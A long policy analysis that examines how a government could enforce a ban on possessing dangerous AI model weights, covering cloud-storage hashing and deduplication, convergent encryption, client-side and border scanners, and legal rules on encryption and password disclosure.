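Anyone who wants possession to stay legal has to explain what a government should do if a published model turns out to let ordinary people kill on a mass scale. The benefits of competition and open research would do little to make up for the danger if a single user could start a pandemic.

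The best reply is that a ban would not bring the copies back either. By the time officials recognised the danger, the people most determined to use the model would probably have it, and how many other people survived would depend on defences that a country must build in advance. There may be time to prepare for cyberattacks. According to Hedlin's *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, found hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser, as the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes, and developers can use those months to fix such flaws before an open model can find them.

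Organisations still have to install the fixes, and seven months is not long for a hospital or water company with old equipment. For Narayanan and Kapoor, the main objection to their view is that resilience requires investment by far more organisations than nonproliferation does. They add that the US government is slow and can more easily justify acting against AI companies than reforming society at large. Defending against biological threats is harder still, because a country may need many months to develop and manufacture a vaccine and vaccinate people.

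Narayanan and Kapoor warn that policymakers who neglect resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures such as nonproliferation, which they expect to be more onerous and less effective. This is a good reason to spend money on defences now, but it is little help to a government that hasn't done so and learns that a catastrophic model is already on thousands of disks. That government might well try a ban, and perhaps scanning too, even if it expected to find only some of the copies. Howard's argument about concentrated power is a reason against building the means of surveillance in advance, which Bostrom favours, because whoever controlled the system would also have it in ordinary times.

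### Factual questions in dispute

Supporters of scanning, supporters of a ban enforced on companies, and opponents of any possession ban disagree partly about values, but also about facts that evidence could help to settle:

- **How many dangerous users a ban on hosts would stop.** The R Street Institute asks whether restricting access to a model controls the capability or only determines who can use it easily. If most dangerous users would give up, scanning adds little. If they would find another copy or another model, a ban on hosts achieves little too.
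- **Where most of the harm would come from.** Rules for companies could prevent many accidents and much careless misuse, but a few determined attackers would ignore them.
- **How quickly defences can improve.** Leaving possession legal is much safer if hospitals, software makers and vaccine manufacturers can prepare before open models catch up with closed ones.
- **Whether a scan would find hidden copies.** The case for scanning everyone is weak if the people who most need to be caught can easily encrypt or alter their files.
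- **How many harmless people a scan would flag.** This depends on how accurate the matching is and on how many ordinary users keep a banned model.
- **Whether the search would stay limited to model weights.** If governments tend to add other material once a system exists, even a very accurate scan could end up costing innocent people a great deal.

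## What scanning cloud accounts would require

Cloud accounts are the easiest private storage to scan, because the files are already on a company's servers and often already read by its software. No large provider appears to search private accounts for model weights, but several search for other things, and much of the same technology would work for weights. How much a scan could find depends mainly on who holds the encryption keys to the files.

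### From upload to account closure

Suppose a customer uploads a prohibited language model with 27 billion weights to an account whose files the provider can read. The model is in the developer's original format, as 12 files totalling 54 gigabytes. Whether or not it scans files, the provider records the account, internet address and time of every customer's uploads, along with each file's name and size. The model is too big for most free accounts, so the provider probably has the customer's payment details as well.

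The software then cuts the files into blocks, which lets an interrupted upload resume and lets the provider spread the data over many disks. Dropbox uses 4-megabyte blocks, so it would split this model into nearly 13,000 blocks. The provider learns nothing new about the customer from the splitting.

The next step is hashing, which many providers already do to detect damaged data. Google Drive calculates SHA-256 hashes for stored files and shares them with outside software the customer has authorised. Dropbox hashes each block and hashes the combined results, so finding prohibited files there would require a list of hashes calculated the same way. A provider without suitable hashes would have to read all its stored data again. At one gigabyte per second for each processor core, 10,000 cores could hash a billion gigabytes in a little over a day, if the disks could supply the data that fast.

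A hash reveals nothing about a file that the provider does not recognise, but a provider that keeps the hashes can use them for years to check old files as the list grows, without opening the files again. If it deletes the hashes after each check, it must reread every file whenever the list changes. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so most providers would probably keep them. They would then have a permanent inventory of their customers' files, which they could search for any file that somebody else also had.

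To detect this model, the hash list would have to include a code for each of the 12 files and for every ready-made shrunken version. Hugging Face publishes the SHA-256 codes of large files, so the people compiling the list could copy the codes for a public model without downloading it. They would have to leave out the small settings and vocabulary files, because lawful models from the same developer often contain identical ones. They would also have to decide how many of the 12 files a customer must hold before the provider reports them, since one file cannot run on its own.

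Publishing the list for a general-purpose model would do little harm. It would let people check their own files and let outsiders confirm that nobody had added other material to the list. A list of CSA image-generators would probably have to stay secret, because some model-sharing sites let users look up a file by its hash, so offenders could use the list to find the models.

After an exact match, a reviewer has little to decide about the file itself, but must still determine whether the customer is allowed to have it, as a laboratory authorised to test dangerous models might be. The reviewer might look at the name on the account, the surrounding folders and any sharing links. This is the first step at which an employee, rather than just software, sees the customer's files.

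The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which sets the EU's current rules for messaging services, requires human confirmation only for suspected grooming and for material that nobody has identified before. Companies can therefore skip it for known images. A similar rule for weights would spare customers human inspection, but the police would receive reports about authorised laboratories.

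Similarity matches would take much more work to review. Running a suspected generator of child sexual abuse images to check its output could create illegal images, so the reviewer would need legal protection.

A report to the authorities would normally contain the customer's name, contact details and recent IP addresses, with the time and details of the match. American law requires providers to report child abuse images they know about and to preserve the reported material for a year, but it does not require them to search for such images. EU rules limit storage to what is strictly necessary, and to 12 months after the company identifies the suspected abuse.

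If a customer's file exactly matched a listed model, the provider could preserve the hash and the account records instead of all 54 gigabytes. Those would show what the customer had, and the authorities could keep a single reference copy of the model to use in every case. If a customer had trained an adapter at home, the provider would have to preserve the file itself, because it might exist nowhere else.

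Finally, the provider may close the account. The EU's rules allow this, but the provider must tell the customer how to complain to it, to a regulator and to a court. A consumer account often holds years of email and photographs and is used to log in to other services, so closing it could harm a wrongly flagged customer far more than losing one file would. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* does not require closure, since a provider can keep its protection by dealing with the file alone.

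### Who holds the keys

Almost every cloud company advertises that it encrypts stored files, but in ordinary consumer accounts the company holds the keys. The encryption protects customers if someone steals a disk from a data centre, though the company can still decrypt any file to show a preview, search its text or scan it.

Businesses can often control their own encryption keys, but this may protect them less than it seems to. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all let a business customer create a key, see when the storage service uses it and withdraw it. While the key is active, the provider's servers use it to decrypt files whenever the customer's software requests them. The provider could hash the files at that point, unless its contract or the law prevented it. Amazon has also offered a version in which the customer sends the key with each request and Amazon discards it afterwards, so Amazon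 could hash a file only during upload or download.

Other services use end-to-end encryption. Proton Drive and Tresorit use it by default, and Apple offers it for iCloud Drive as an option called Advanced Data Protection. Google sells organisations a similar feature, client-side encryption, in which the organisation's own key service supplies the keys. Google cannot read the files, though the organisation's employees may not control the keys. Anyone with an ordinary account can also prevent the provider from reading a file by encrypting it before uploading it.

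| Type of storage | Examples | What the provider could hash |
|---|---|---|
| Files the provider can read | Personal Google Drive, OneDrive and Dropbox accounts; iCloud Drive with default settings | Any file at any time |
| Keys the customer controls, used on the provider's servers | Amazon, Microsoft and Google business storage with customer-managed keys | Any file while the key is available |
| End-to-end encrypted files | Proton Drive; Tresorit; iCloud Drive with Advanced Data Protection; Google's client-side encryption | Only the encrypted data, apart from any fingerprints of the original that the service keeps |

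Rented servers are harder to scan because the provider often supplies a virtual disk, which it handles as numbered blocks without keeping track of the files on it. To find a model there, the provider would have to copy the disk and work out where each file begins and ends. This is technically possible, since security companies already do it for businesses that ask them to look for malicious software. But compulsory scanning would mean opening a customer's whole working system, which is considerably more intrusive than looking up a hash that the storage service has already calculated.

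### Finding a file through its duplicates

If 10,000 customers store the same 54-gigabyte model, separate copies take up 540 terabytes. A provider can save nearly all of that space by deduplication, which means keeping one copy of each block of data and recording which accounts use it. In the version that saves the most bandwidth, the customer's device first sends only a block's hash. If the server already has a block with that hash, it adds the account to the record and the device skips the upload.

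A provider that deduplicates stored blocks across all its customers already has most of a scanning system. It can find everyone who holds a listed model by looking up the hashes of the model's blocks and checking which accounts are linked to them, without opening anyone's files. It learns nothing about customers who have none of those blocks.

Outsiders can sometimes also learn whether a service already stores a particular file. In 2010 the researchers Danny Harnik, Benny Pinkas and Alexandra Shulman-Peleg showed that a person could begin uploading a file and watch whether the service requested the data. If it did not, another customer already had the file. Providers can prevent this by always accepting the whole upload and removing duplicates afterwards, which saves disk space but not bandwidth.

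Ordinary encryption defeats deduplication, because two customers with different keys turn the same file into different encrypted data. Convergent encryption, which researchers at Microsoft described in 2002, gets round this by calculating the key from the file itself:

1. The device hashes the file *F* to get a key, *K* = *H*(*F*).
2. It encrypts the file with that key to get the encrypted data, *C* = *E*(*K*, *F*).
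3. It encrypts *K* with a key belonging to the customer and stores the result beside *C*.

The same file always produces the same *K* and therefore the same *C*, so the provider can store *C* once. A provider that never had the file cannot work out *K* or read the contents. But if somebody gives the provider a prohibited model, it can carry out steps 1 and 2 and search its servers for the resulting *C*. A match shows that a customer stored exactly that model, even though the provider cannot decrypt the customer's other files.

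However, the other files are not always safe. Suppose an employer sends out payslips that are identical except for the salary, a whole number below 200,000. A provider with the template could produce and encrypt every possible version, then see which one a particular employee had stored. Such guessing works only when few possibilities remain, so it would not reveal a novel or a home-trained model. The provider can check for a published model without guessing because anyone can obtain the original.

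Services can block both kinds of confirmation by mixing a secret into the calculation of the key. If each customer has a different secret, identical files produce different encrypted data and the provider can no longer deduplicate between customers. The storage system Tahoe-LAFS adopted this defence after its developers learned of the guessing attack. With this defence, a provider with many customers storing the same large models would need much more disk space.

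Apple's security guide describes a form of convergent encryption for iCloud, in which the software cuts each file into chunks and derives each chunk's key from its contents. By default, Apple can also obtain the keys. The optional Advanced Data Protection setting prevents this with end-to-end encryption, but according to Apple's documentation, the company still keeps checksums of the files' contents, partly to remove duplicates. A checksum works much like a hash, so unless the calculation includes a secret that differs between accounts, Apple could presumably calculate the checksum of a listed model and look for matches despite the end-to-end encryption.

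### What cloud companies already look for

The large consumer services look for child sexual abuse images. Microsoft helped to develop PhotoDNA, which matches similar photographs, and uses it on OneDrive. Google compares uploads with hashes of known images and uses software to detect new ones. Companies differ widely in how much effort they make. In 2023 Google sent about 1.47 million reports to the American clearing house for such reports, and Apple sent 267. Those totals cover all their services, but the gap is too large to reflect only differences in what their customers store.

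Some services also check for copyright infringement. In 2014 Dropbox confirmed that it compares the hash of any file a customer shares by link with the hashes of files it has blocked after copyright complaints. It said it did not look at files in private folders. A provider could likewise block links to prohibited weights while leaving private copies alone. That would hinder distribution with little loss of privacy, but it would not enforce a ban on possession.

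Malware scanning is common too, though often unsuitable for files as large as models. Google Drive does not scan files above 100 megabytes for viruses and warns people who download them. A virus scanner has to search inside a file for suspicious code, which takes longer as the file grows, while looking up an existing hash takes the same time regardless of file size.

Companies that rent storage to businesses generally leave scanning to the customer. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell tools that search a business's files for credit card numbers, personal data or malicious software, and the business decides where to use them and receives the results. Compulsory scanning for weights would reverse that arrangement, because the provider would be looking for evidence against its customer. Under American law, a government order to search might make the provider an agent of the state.

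### What European law allows

The EU has debated scanning in detail since 2022, but only for detecting child sexual abuse. Its privacy directive for electronic communications normally protects the confidentiality of messages. Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 currently lifts part of that protection so that messaging and webmail companies can voluntarily scan for abuse material and grooming. The regulation applies until 3 April 2028, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

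An earlier version expired on 3 April 2026 after the European Parliament rejected an extension. The next day, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would continue scanning, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation*. The largest companies were evidently willing to scan without a clear legal basis, so the permission may matter most to smaller or more cautious companies.

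The regulation would not authorise a search for model weights. It allows scanning for the "sole purpose" of detecting and removing abuse material, detecting grooming, and reporting both. Its definition of abuse material covers pornographic images and performances involving children, so even a model that generates child abuse images appears to fall outside the definition. The regulation also excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" extend that exclusion to scanning a message on the sender's device before it is encrypted.

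The regulation does not cover private file storage either. It lifts a restriction on communications services, and a company that only stores files is not a communications service. Until December 2020, the restriction did not apply to messaging and webmail, and only the EU's general data protection law governed scanning there. Storage services still seem to be governed only by that law, so they need a lawful ground for examining customers' data but do not need the regulation's exemption.

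The permanent rules under negotiation could change that. In May 2026 the government then chairing the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, proposed letting hosting companies search private content on their own initiative. This includes "content stored in clouds", according to the Council's *Presidency compromise texts* (2026). Companies would have to notify a new EU Centre, and national authorities could suspend the searches. In its comments to the Council, Bulgaria supported searches by hosting companies. In June the Council's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2026) reported that the Parliament remained very critical of any such search of private content, even for known images.

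A duty to scan every cloud account for model weights would go well beyond what either the Council of the EU or the European Parliament is seeking for abuse material. The Council's *State of play of interinstitutional negotiations and Presidency compromise texts* (2026) records that neither institution's negotiating mandate includes general detection orders, which would compel scanning of everyone. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Parliament wants compulsory searches limited to particular users and known material, with a judge's approval. If the Council won on every point, a cloud company could choose to scan private storage for abuse material, but an authority could compel it to search only specific users' private content.

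The governments also disagree about what voluntary scanning should look for. At least nine want it to cover known images, new images and grooming, while others would leave out grooming or allow only known images, according to a German diplomatic cable summarised in *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. Lawmakers would face a similar choice with model weights. They could limit scanning to exact copies of listed models, the equivalent of known images, or extend it to new images' equivalent, altered or unlisted models. Providers could find altered or unlisted models only with less reliable methods.

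Whether the permanent rules will cover encrypted communications is still in dispute. The Council's June note lists them as within scope, but with no duty to decrypt them or create access to them. The December digest describes them as provisionally excluded. Under either version, a provider that does not hold the keys could not read end-to-end encrypted storage.

Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that Ireland, which now chairs the Council, proposed removing the explicit protection of end-to-end encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that the change could let companies scan content on customers' devices before it is encrypted.

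National ambassadors discussed the proposals on 2 December 2026, and Reuter reported that day that important points were still unresolved. The Internet Watch Foundation urged Ireland to reach an agreement "without delay" (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The negotiators are due to meet on 8 December. If they don't agree, messaging companies can continue voluntary scanning under the temporary regulation until April 2028, while private file storage will remain under general data protection law.

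## What scanning personal computers would require

A cloud company cannot read a model that a customer encrypted before uploading it, but a computer has to decrypt the weights to run them. Software on the owner's machine could therefore find files that the cloud company's scan would miss. To enforce a ban on possession, that software would have to run on almost every computer in the country, including those whose owners did not want it.

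### Reading every drive

An ordinary program can open only the files that its user may open, and phone operating systems also stop most apps from accessing one another's data. A weights file can be in any folder and any user's account, so a scanner would need the same access as the operating system. It would also need to read external drives, memory sticks and home file servers, which can hold models too big for the computer's disk.

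*Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) compares the places where a client-side scanner could run. A scanner inside one app covers only that app, and people who object can switch to another. A scanner attached to a single service, such as photo backup, checks only what passes through it. A scanner in the operating system can monitor everything, and someone who misused it or exploited a fault in it could copy all the owner's data, record passwords or turn on the microphone.

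A search for weights would have to run at the operating-system level, because people can copy a model from a drive and run it without any particular app or service. This is also the most dangerous kind of scanning. In 2009 China ordered manufacturers to supply new personal computers with Green Dam, a filter advertised as blocking pornography. According to Abelson and colleagues, Green Dam also searched for phrases such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned spiritual movement, and reported them to the authorities. A programming fault let any website that a Green Dam user visited take control of the computer. The government dropped the general requirement that summer after protests.

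### Updating the list and reporting matches

The scanner would need a current hash list, which the software company could send with its normal system updates. Hashes for 100,000 weights files, at 32 bytes each, would take up only 3.2 megabytes.

Keeping the list secret would be harder than on a cloud server, because every computer would hold a copy. The Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF and Cyacomb Contraband Filter* describes a version for police, made with the Edinburgh company Cyacomb from the codes of 2.2 million abuse images. Officers can use it to match files on a suspect's device, but not to recreate the original images or search for them. Police forces control that filter themselves, whereas a compulsory scanner would also give the list to people who have prohibited weights.

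A secret list also prevents owners from checking what the scanner looks for. Abelson and colleagues conclude that secrecy and accountability are incompatible here, because everyone would have to trust each organisation that contributed codes, its staff and its computer security. A government could avoid much of this problem by publishing the list where it is safe to do so.

The scanner would then have to report any matches. Abelson and colleagues think that reporting directly to police stations around the world would create uncontrollable security risks, and that reporting to a single agency in each country would raise serious questions about oversight. Cloud companies already have staff who check reports. Cloud customers also have accounts with verified payment details, which a home computer lacks. The scanner could send a serial number, an internet address and the name of the user who was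 logged in. On a family computer, none of these would establish who downloaded the model or who knew it was there, and a case under the British offence could depend on those facts.

### Protecting the scanner from the owner

The owner of a personal computer normally has administrator rights and can remove any program. If owners could uninstall the scanner, it would remain mostly on the computers of people who have no prohibited weights. The government would therefore have to build it into the operating system and stop owners from changing that part.

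A law could impose this duty on Microsoft for Windows and on Apple for macOS. Both would probably object, as Microsoft did to proposals for government surveillance functions in the 1990s and Apple did in 2016. If the government supplied the code, the companies would also want proof that it contained no hidden functions, and Abelson and colleagues consider such proof impossible. They retell a story about Robert Morris, then chief scientist of the US National Security Agency's computer security centre, who was certain that the agency could find any back door in a program of fewer than 10,000 lines. James Gosler of Sandia National Laboratories hid back doors in a program of fewer than 3,000 lines, and Morris's team failed to find them.

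Linux poses a different problem because no single company controls it. Its licence gives anyone the right to download the source code, change it and build a working system from the result. If a law made the main developers include a scanner, other people could publish versions without one. To stop them, legislators would have to ban people from distributing, and perhaps from possessing, operating systems that lacked the scanner.

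They could enforce that second ban through hardware. Most recent PCs have Secure Boot, which checks a digital signature before the operating system starts. Owners can usually turn it off or add their own keys, and a scanning law would have to remove that choice so that computers started only approved systems. More than a billion people accept that iPhones start only Apple's software, but people who dislike this can buy something else. Under a scanning law, anyone who wanted to write an operating system or keep an old computer useful with Linux would need approval from whoever held the signing keys. Most of these people have no interest in prohibited models. Existing home computers would lack the new restriction, and many will keep working for years.

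### How antivirus software differs

Antivirus programs already read almost as much as a compulsory scanner would. They run with high privileges, examine internal and external drives, download new lists of known malware every day and often send suspicious files to their makers. Some also resist removal to prevent malicious software from switching them off, though an administrator still can.

The owner of a computer chooses an antivirus program, receives its warnings and wants it to work, whereas a compulsory scanner would report on the owner to somebody else. Abelson and colleagues treat this as the main distinction between the two, and it affects security as well as privacy. Owners can replace a faulty antivirus program, but they could not drop a compulsory scanner, and its faults would hurt them more than the agency that received its reports.

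Even a competent company can make a damaging mistake with software this privileged. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Those were less than 1% of Windows computers, and their owners had chosen the product. A similar mistake in a compulsory scanner could affect nearly every computer in a country at once.

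### How long a scan takes

A recent laptop with a solid-state drive can read and hash roughly one gigabyte a second. Hard disks are slower. *Fast contraband detection in large capacity disk drives* (Penrose, Buchanan and Macfarlane, 2015) cites 200 megabytes a second for a fast one.

| What the scanner hashes | Speed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 54-gigabyte model | 1 gigabyte a second | 54 seconds |
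| A 500-gigabyte model | 1 gigabyte a second | 8 minutes 20 seconds |
| A full 2-terabyte drive | 1 gigabyte a second | 33 minutes 20 seconds |
| A full 2-terabyte external hard disk | 200 megabytes a second | 2 hours 47 minutes |

The scanner would rarely have to hash a whole drive. After the first scan, it could keep the hashes and check only new or changed files. It could also check file sizes first, though this works only for finding exact copies, which are always the same size as the original. If the list included the size of each prohibited file, the scanner could skip nearly every other file, including the owner's letters, without opening it.

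The British border scan takes about 15 seconds, according to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. At one gigabyte a second, software could read 15 gigabytes in that time, which is 3% of the 500-gigabyte model or less than 1% of the 2-terabyte drive. The scan therefore cannot be hashing every file on a large device.

### What the border scan examines

The factsheet describes a scan that checks a device for files in the Child Abuse Image Database, the Home Office's collection of material from police investigations. The scan downloads nothing, and if it finds a match, it alerts the officer without displaying the image. Pauline Latham, the MP who called for the power in a December 2023 debate (Parallel Parliament, 2023), also described a search for the codes of known files. Neither account specifies which parts of a device the software reads.

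The scanner used at the border may stop at the first match. DIGIT reports that the Home Office database system and British police already use scanning technology from Cyan Forensics, now called Cyacomb, so the border scanner could plausibly use its software too, though this is unconfirmed. In Forensic Focus' interview *Cyacomb Examiner and Cyacomb Offender Manager Tools*, the company says that if there is something to find, its software will find it in the first few seconds, but scanning a whole device takes longer. *Cyacomb tool spots altered child abuse images faster* (Salivio, 2026) reports that the method the company added in March 2026 to catch altered images takes minutes.

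Another possibility is sampling, which Penrose and colleagues developed after talking to Scottish police analysts. Their program reads randomly chosen blocks of 4,096 bytes from the disk, ignoring files and folders, and compares each block with a list of codes for blocks of known files. If a file fills a fraction *f* of the disk, the chance that *k* random blocks all miss it is approximately (1 − *f*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

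This method suits model weights far better than photographs. A 13.5-gigabyte model fills 0.675% of a 2-terabyte drive, so reading about 1,020 random blocks would give a 99.9% chance of finding part of it. Those blocks total only 4 megabytes, which even a hard disk could read in a second or two. The 500-gigabyte model would require only 25 blocks. A 100-kilobyte photograph occupies just 25 blocks, so the program would have to read about a quarter of the drive for the same chance of finding it. A clean result after 15 seconds would therefore be weak evidence that a large drive held no abuse images, but a sampling scan of the same length could almost rule out an unaltered copy of a listed model.

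Sampling requires a longer list, because every block of every model needs its own code. The 500-gigabyte model has about 122 million blocks, and their codes would take up 2 gigabytes at 16 bytes each. Penrose and colleagues shrink their list with a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed block but occasionally reports an unlisted one. A scanner would therefore need to confirm each match. Their program also reads space that the computer treats as empty, so someone who deleted a model when the ban began could still be flagged until the drive cleared or reused that space.

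### The border power and its trial

Under the Act, a Border Force officer who reasonably suspects that a device contains child sexual abuse material can require the traveller to unlock it for a scan. Officers could previously make people hand over a device but not unlock it. A traveller who refuses without reasonable cause commits an offence, and officers can then arrest them, seize the device and download everything on it. The Home Office's *Economic Note 1008* describes the offence as an incentive to comply. A narrow scan therefore protects a traveller's other files only if the traveller agrees to it.

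Latham pointed to New Zealand, where a 2018 law lets customs officers demand access to a traveller's device and provides for a $5,000 fine and seizure of the device if the traveller refuses. She said other countries with such powers typically do not require reasonable suspicion, but proposed that Britain should.

Before the Act, Border Force tested the scan on people who consented. More than 80% of those asked agreed. Officers examined 44 devices, and 70% of them, or about 31, yielded "actionable intelligence". According to the factsheet, 33% of this intelligence was relevant to child protection, which would be about ten devices if each is counted once. The National Crime Agency and the police rated the intelligence as high value. The factsheet also mentions investigations and arrests, but not how many.

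A rate of 70% cannot be typical of travellers in general. Officers presumably approached people they already had reason to suspect, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the software, and it can't be used to estimate how often a scan of everybody would find something. Two-thirds of the intelligence had nothing to do with child protection, which is odd given the government's statement that the scan detects only known abuse material. Perhaps officers learned the rest by questioning people or examining the devices in some other way.

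The government accepts that the scan will miss illegal images not yet in the database. A similar scan for models would miss an adapter trained at home. The financial case is also uncertain. The Home Office estimated that the border power and three related measures would together cost between £28 million and £88 million, but it lacked the evidence to put a monetary value on their benefits.

The border scan avoids the hardest requirements of a compulsory scanner. An officer runs the software on a suspect's device and returns the device if nothing turns up. Nobody has to change the operating system, install a list on the traveller's computer or stop the owner from removing anything. The border scan is therefore a poor precedent for putting a scanner on everyone's computer, though it is a useful one for searching suspects' devices.

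### Apple's photo scanner

In August 2021 Apple announced a scanner that would have stayed on people's devices. Apple's *Expanded Protections for Children* (2021) describes a system for finding known abuse images among photos on their way to iCloud Photos, the company's online photo library:

1. The phone calculates a code called a NeuralHash for each photo. Resizing or slightly cropping the photo does not change the code.
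2. It compares the code with an encrypted list in the operating system, using a technique called private set intersection. The phone cannot tell whether the photo matched, and Apple learns nothing about photos that did not.
3. It uploads the photo with a "safety voucher", which contains the encrypted result and a small copy of the picture.
4. If the account reaches a threshold number of matches, Apple can decrypt the matching vouchers. An employee looks at the small copies and, if they show abuse, closes the account and reports it to the American clearing house.

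Apple's design enforced the threshold with secret sharing, which splits a key into pieces. Two points determine a straight line, but infinitely many lines pass through a single point. If the key is where the line crosses an axis and each matching photo supplies a point, Apple needs two matches to recover the key and learns nothing about it from one. More complicated curves need more points, and Apple expected to require 30. Phones would also send fake vouchers to keep Apple from counting matches below the threshold.

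Apple (2021) tested NeuralHash on 100 million photos that did not show abuse and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million and set the threshold at 30 matches, so that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be below one in a trillion. The arithmetic is sound for accidental matches. At the assumed rate, an account with 5 million photos would have five false matches on average, and if they were independent, the chance of reaching 30 would be about 3 in 100 trillion. The calculation does not cover deliberate matches, and outsiders soon made harmless pictures with the same NeuralHash codes as other images.

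Apple also tried to prevent tampering with the list. Each entry had to come from child safety organisations in at least two countries, and every user worldwide would receive the same list. Apple would publish a code for the whole list so that users could check that theirs was the official one.

Apple postponed the plan within weeks and dropped it in December 2022, according to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023). Erik Neuenschwander, Apple's director of user privacy and child safety, wrote in a letter to a child safety group that the company could not carry out the plan "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", as quoted in TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo Scanning* (2023). He argued that scanning everyone's private iCloud data would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, and that scanning for one type of content "opens the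 door for bulk surveillance" (Apple, 2023). In a passage quoted by Cult of Mac, he added that scanning on other platforms had harmed innocent people who shared ordinary pictures of their babies.

Apple's reversal deserves some weight because the company had excellent engineers and had already defended the plan in public. But Apple also markets its products on privacy, and the letter does not identify which part of the design failed. The baby pictures are a weak argument against this design, since the best-known case involved software that classifies new photographs, which Apple had not proposed. The worry about surveillance is stronger, because a government could order Apple to lower the threshold or add to the list, and the cryptography that would keep Apple from seeing matches below the threshold could not prevent such an order.

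A scanner for exact copies of model weights could be simpler than Apple's. Accidental matches would be practically impossible, so it would not need a threshold, and a threshold of 30 would be useless anyway because one prohibited model is enough to do harm. But it would lose the main limit on Apple's design, which examined only photos being uploaded to iCloud Photos, so users could opt out by turning that service off.

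### Which objections apply to model files

Landau's short article *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021) rejects the argument by supporters of scanning that people without forbidden files have nothing to fear. The full study, which Landau co-wrote, finds no design that would substantially help the police without putting law-abiding people's privacy and security at undue risk.

Its objections about accuracy apply least to weights. An error rate of one in a thousand would leave companies with millions of messages to review. Someone who obtained the codes from Microsoft's PhotoDNA could turn them back into rough thumbnails of the victims. Exact hashes of weights files don't produce false matches at that rate and can't be turned back into the weights.

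The security objections apply in full, because they depend on the scanner's privileges rather than what it looks for. Criminals, foreign intelligence services and dishonest insiders could try to take over software that reads every file and receives regular instructions from outside. Abusive partners could too, and they often have physical access to the device. Abelson and colleagues also warn that many older Android phones no longer receive security updates. Old laptops have the same problem, so a compulsory scanner could leave them with known flaws that nobody would fix.

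The objection that scanning could expand to other files is stronger for weights than for photographs. Apple's NeuralHash worked only on images, so a government that wanted to find documents would have needed new software. A SHA-256 code can represent any file, and nobody can tell from the code whether the file is a language model or a leaked government report. Adding the report would take one more line on the list. Apple's two-country rule would not necessarily prevent this, and Abelson and colleagues ask what Apple would do if Russia and Belarus submitted the same list. Police in Xinjiang have already searched residents' phones for listed files.

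They also point out that the average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, which gave investigators a reason to reserve wiretaps for serious cases. But once a scanner is on every computer, searching for one more file costs almost nothing. The authors consider scanning under a court order more consistent with privacy and human rights law. If the police installed a scanner only on the suspect's computer, other people could keep control of their operating systems and would not need to have a secret list on their machines.

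## What encryption hides from a scan

Two people might download the same prohibited weights, with one leaving them in a downloads folder and the other keeping them in an archive encrypted with a password. A scan will find only the first person's copy. To find the second, a state would have to obtain the password, get into the computer while the archive is open, or break the encryption.

### Why an encrypted archive matches nothing

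Archive programs use symmetric encryption, in which the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the way to protect stored files, with the user decrypting the data to work on it and keeping it encrypted the rest of the time. The most widely used method is the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES).

In one common arrangement, the software uses AES and the key to produce a long stream of bits that look random. Wherever the stream contains a 1, it flips the corresponding bit of the file. Making the same flips again recovers the original. Here are the same eight bits of a model under two keys:

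| | Key A | Key B |
|---|---|---|
| Bits of the model | 01101100 | 01101100 |
| Stream produced from the key | 10110010 | 00011101 |
| Encrypted bits | 11011110 | 01110001 |

Two copies of the same model encrypted with different keys have nothing in common that would show they came from the same model. Their hashes differ from each other and from the model's hash on the list of prohibited files. Nobody could list every encrypted version, because AES keys are at least 128 bits long, which gives each model at least 2<sup>128</sup> (about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>) possible versions. The convergent encryption that some cloud services use is an exception, because it produces the same encrypted file from every copy.

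Similarity matching also fails on encrypted files. Abelson and colleagues note that both of the main methods for recognising images need the unencrypted content. Matching weights needs it too, because encryption's random bit flips destroy the broad pattern of the numbers as well as their last digits. Blocks sampled from an encrypted archive would match nothing for the same reason.

### What stays visible

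A scanner can still detect an encrypted file's size, when it appeared and that its contents look random. Encryption barely changes the size, so a 54-gigabyte model produces an archive of about 54 gigabytes. A program can test for randomness by counting how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs. In an English document a few values dominate, while in an encrypted file they all occur about equally often.

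Many harmless files can also be large, recent and encrypted, such as a laptop backup, a disk image (a copy of a whole drive in one file) or a company's payroll records. Compressed video also looks random in a simple count of byte values. Many phones and new computers encrypt their entire drives by default, so anyone who removed and examined one would find hundreds of gigabytes of apparently random data.

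Kamara and colleagues conclude that analysing this kind of surrounding information and taking reports from users are the ways to moderate encrypted services that are most likely to preserve privacy. These methods work better for messages than for storage. A messaging company can notice an account that contacts thousands of strangers, and the strangers can complain. A file that stays in private storage has no recipient who could report it.

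A law could require software to check files before encryption, but this would put a compulsory scanner on everyone's computer, and the scanner could not open archives that were already encrypted. The law could also require companies to keep recovery keys for the state. Without either measure, the authorities would have to start with a particular person or file.

### Ordering people to give up passwords

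Since October 2007, British police who have lawfully obtained encrypted material have been able to serve a notice requiring someone to make it readable, under section 49 of the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000. They usually need a judge's permission. They must reasonably believe that the person has the key, that the demand is necessary and proportionate, and that they have no other reasonably practicable way to read the material. The recipient can normally supply the decrypted files instead of the password, which limits the intrusion if the same password protects other things.

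Knowingly refusing to hand over a key carries up to two years in prison, or five in national security cases and some cases involving indecent images of children. If prosecutors show that a person once had the key, the court presumes that they still have it unless there is enough evidence to put that in doubt. If there is, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person still has the key. This partly protects people who have forgotten a password, but someone with an old backup might struggle to produce evidence that they forgot it.

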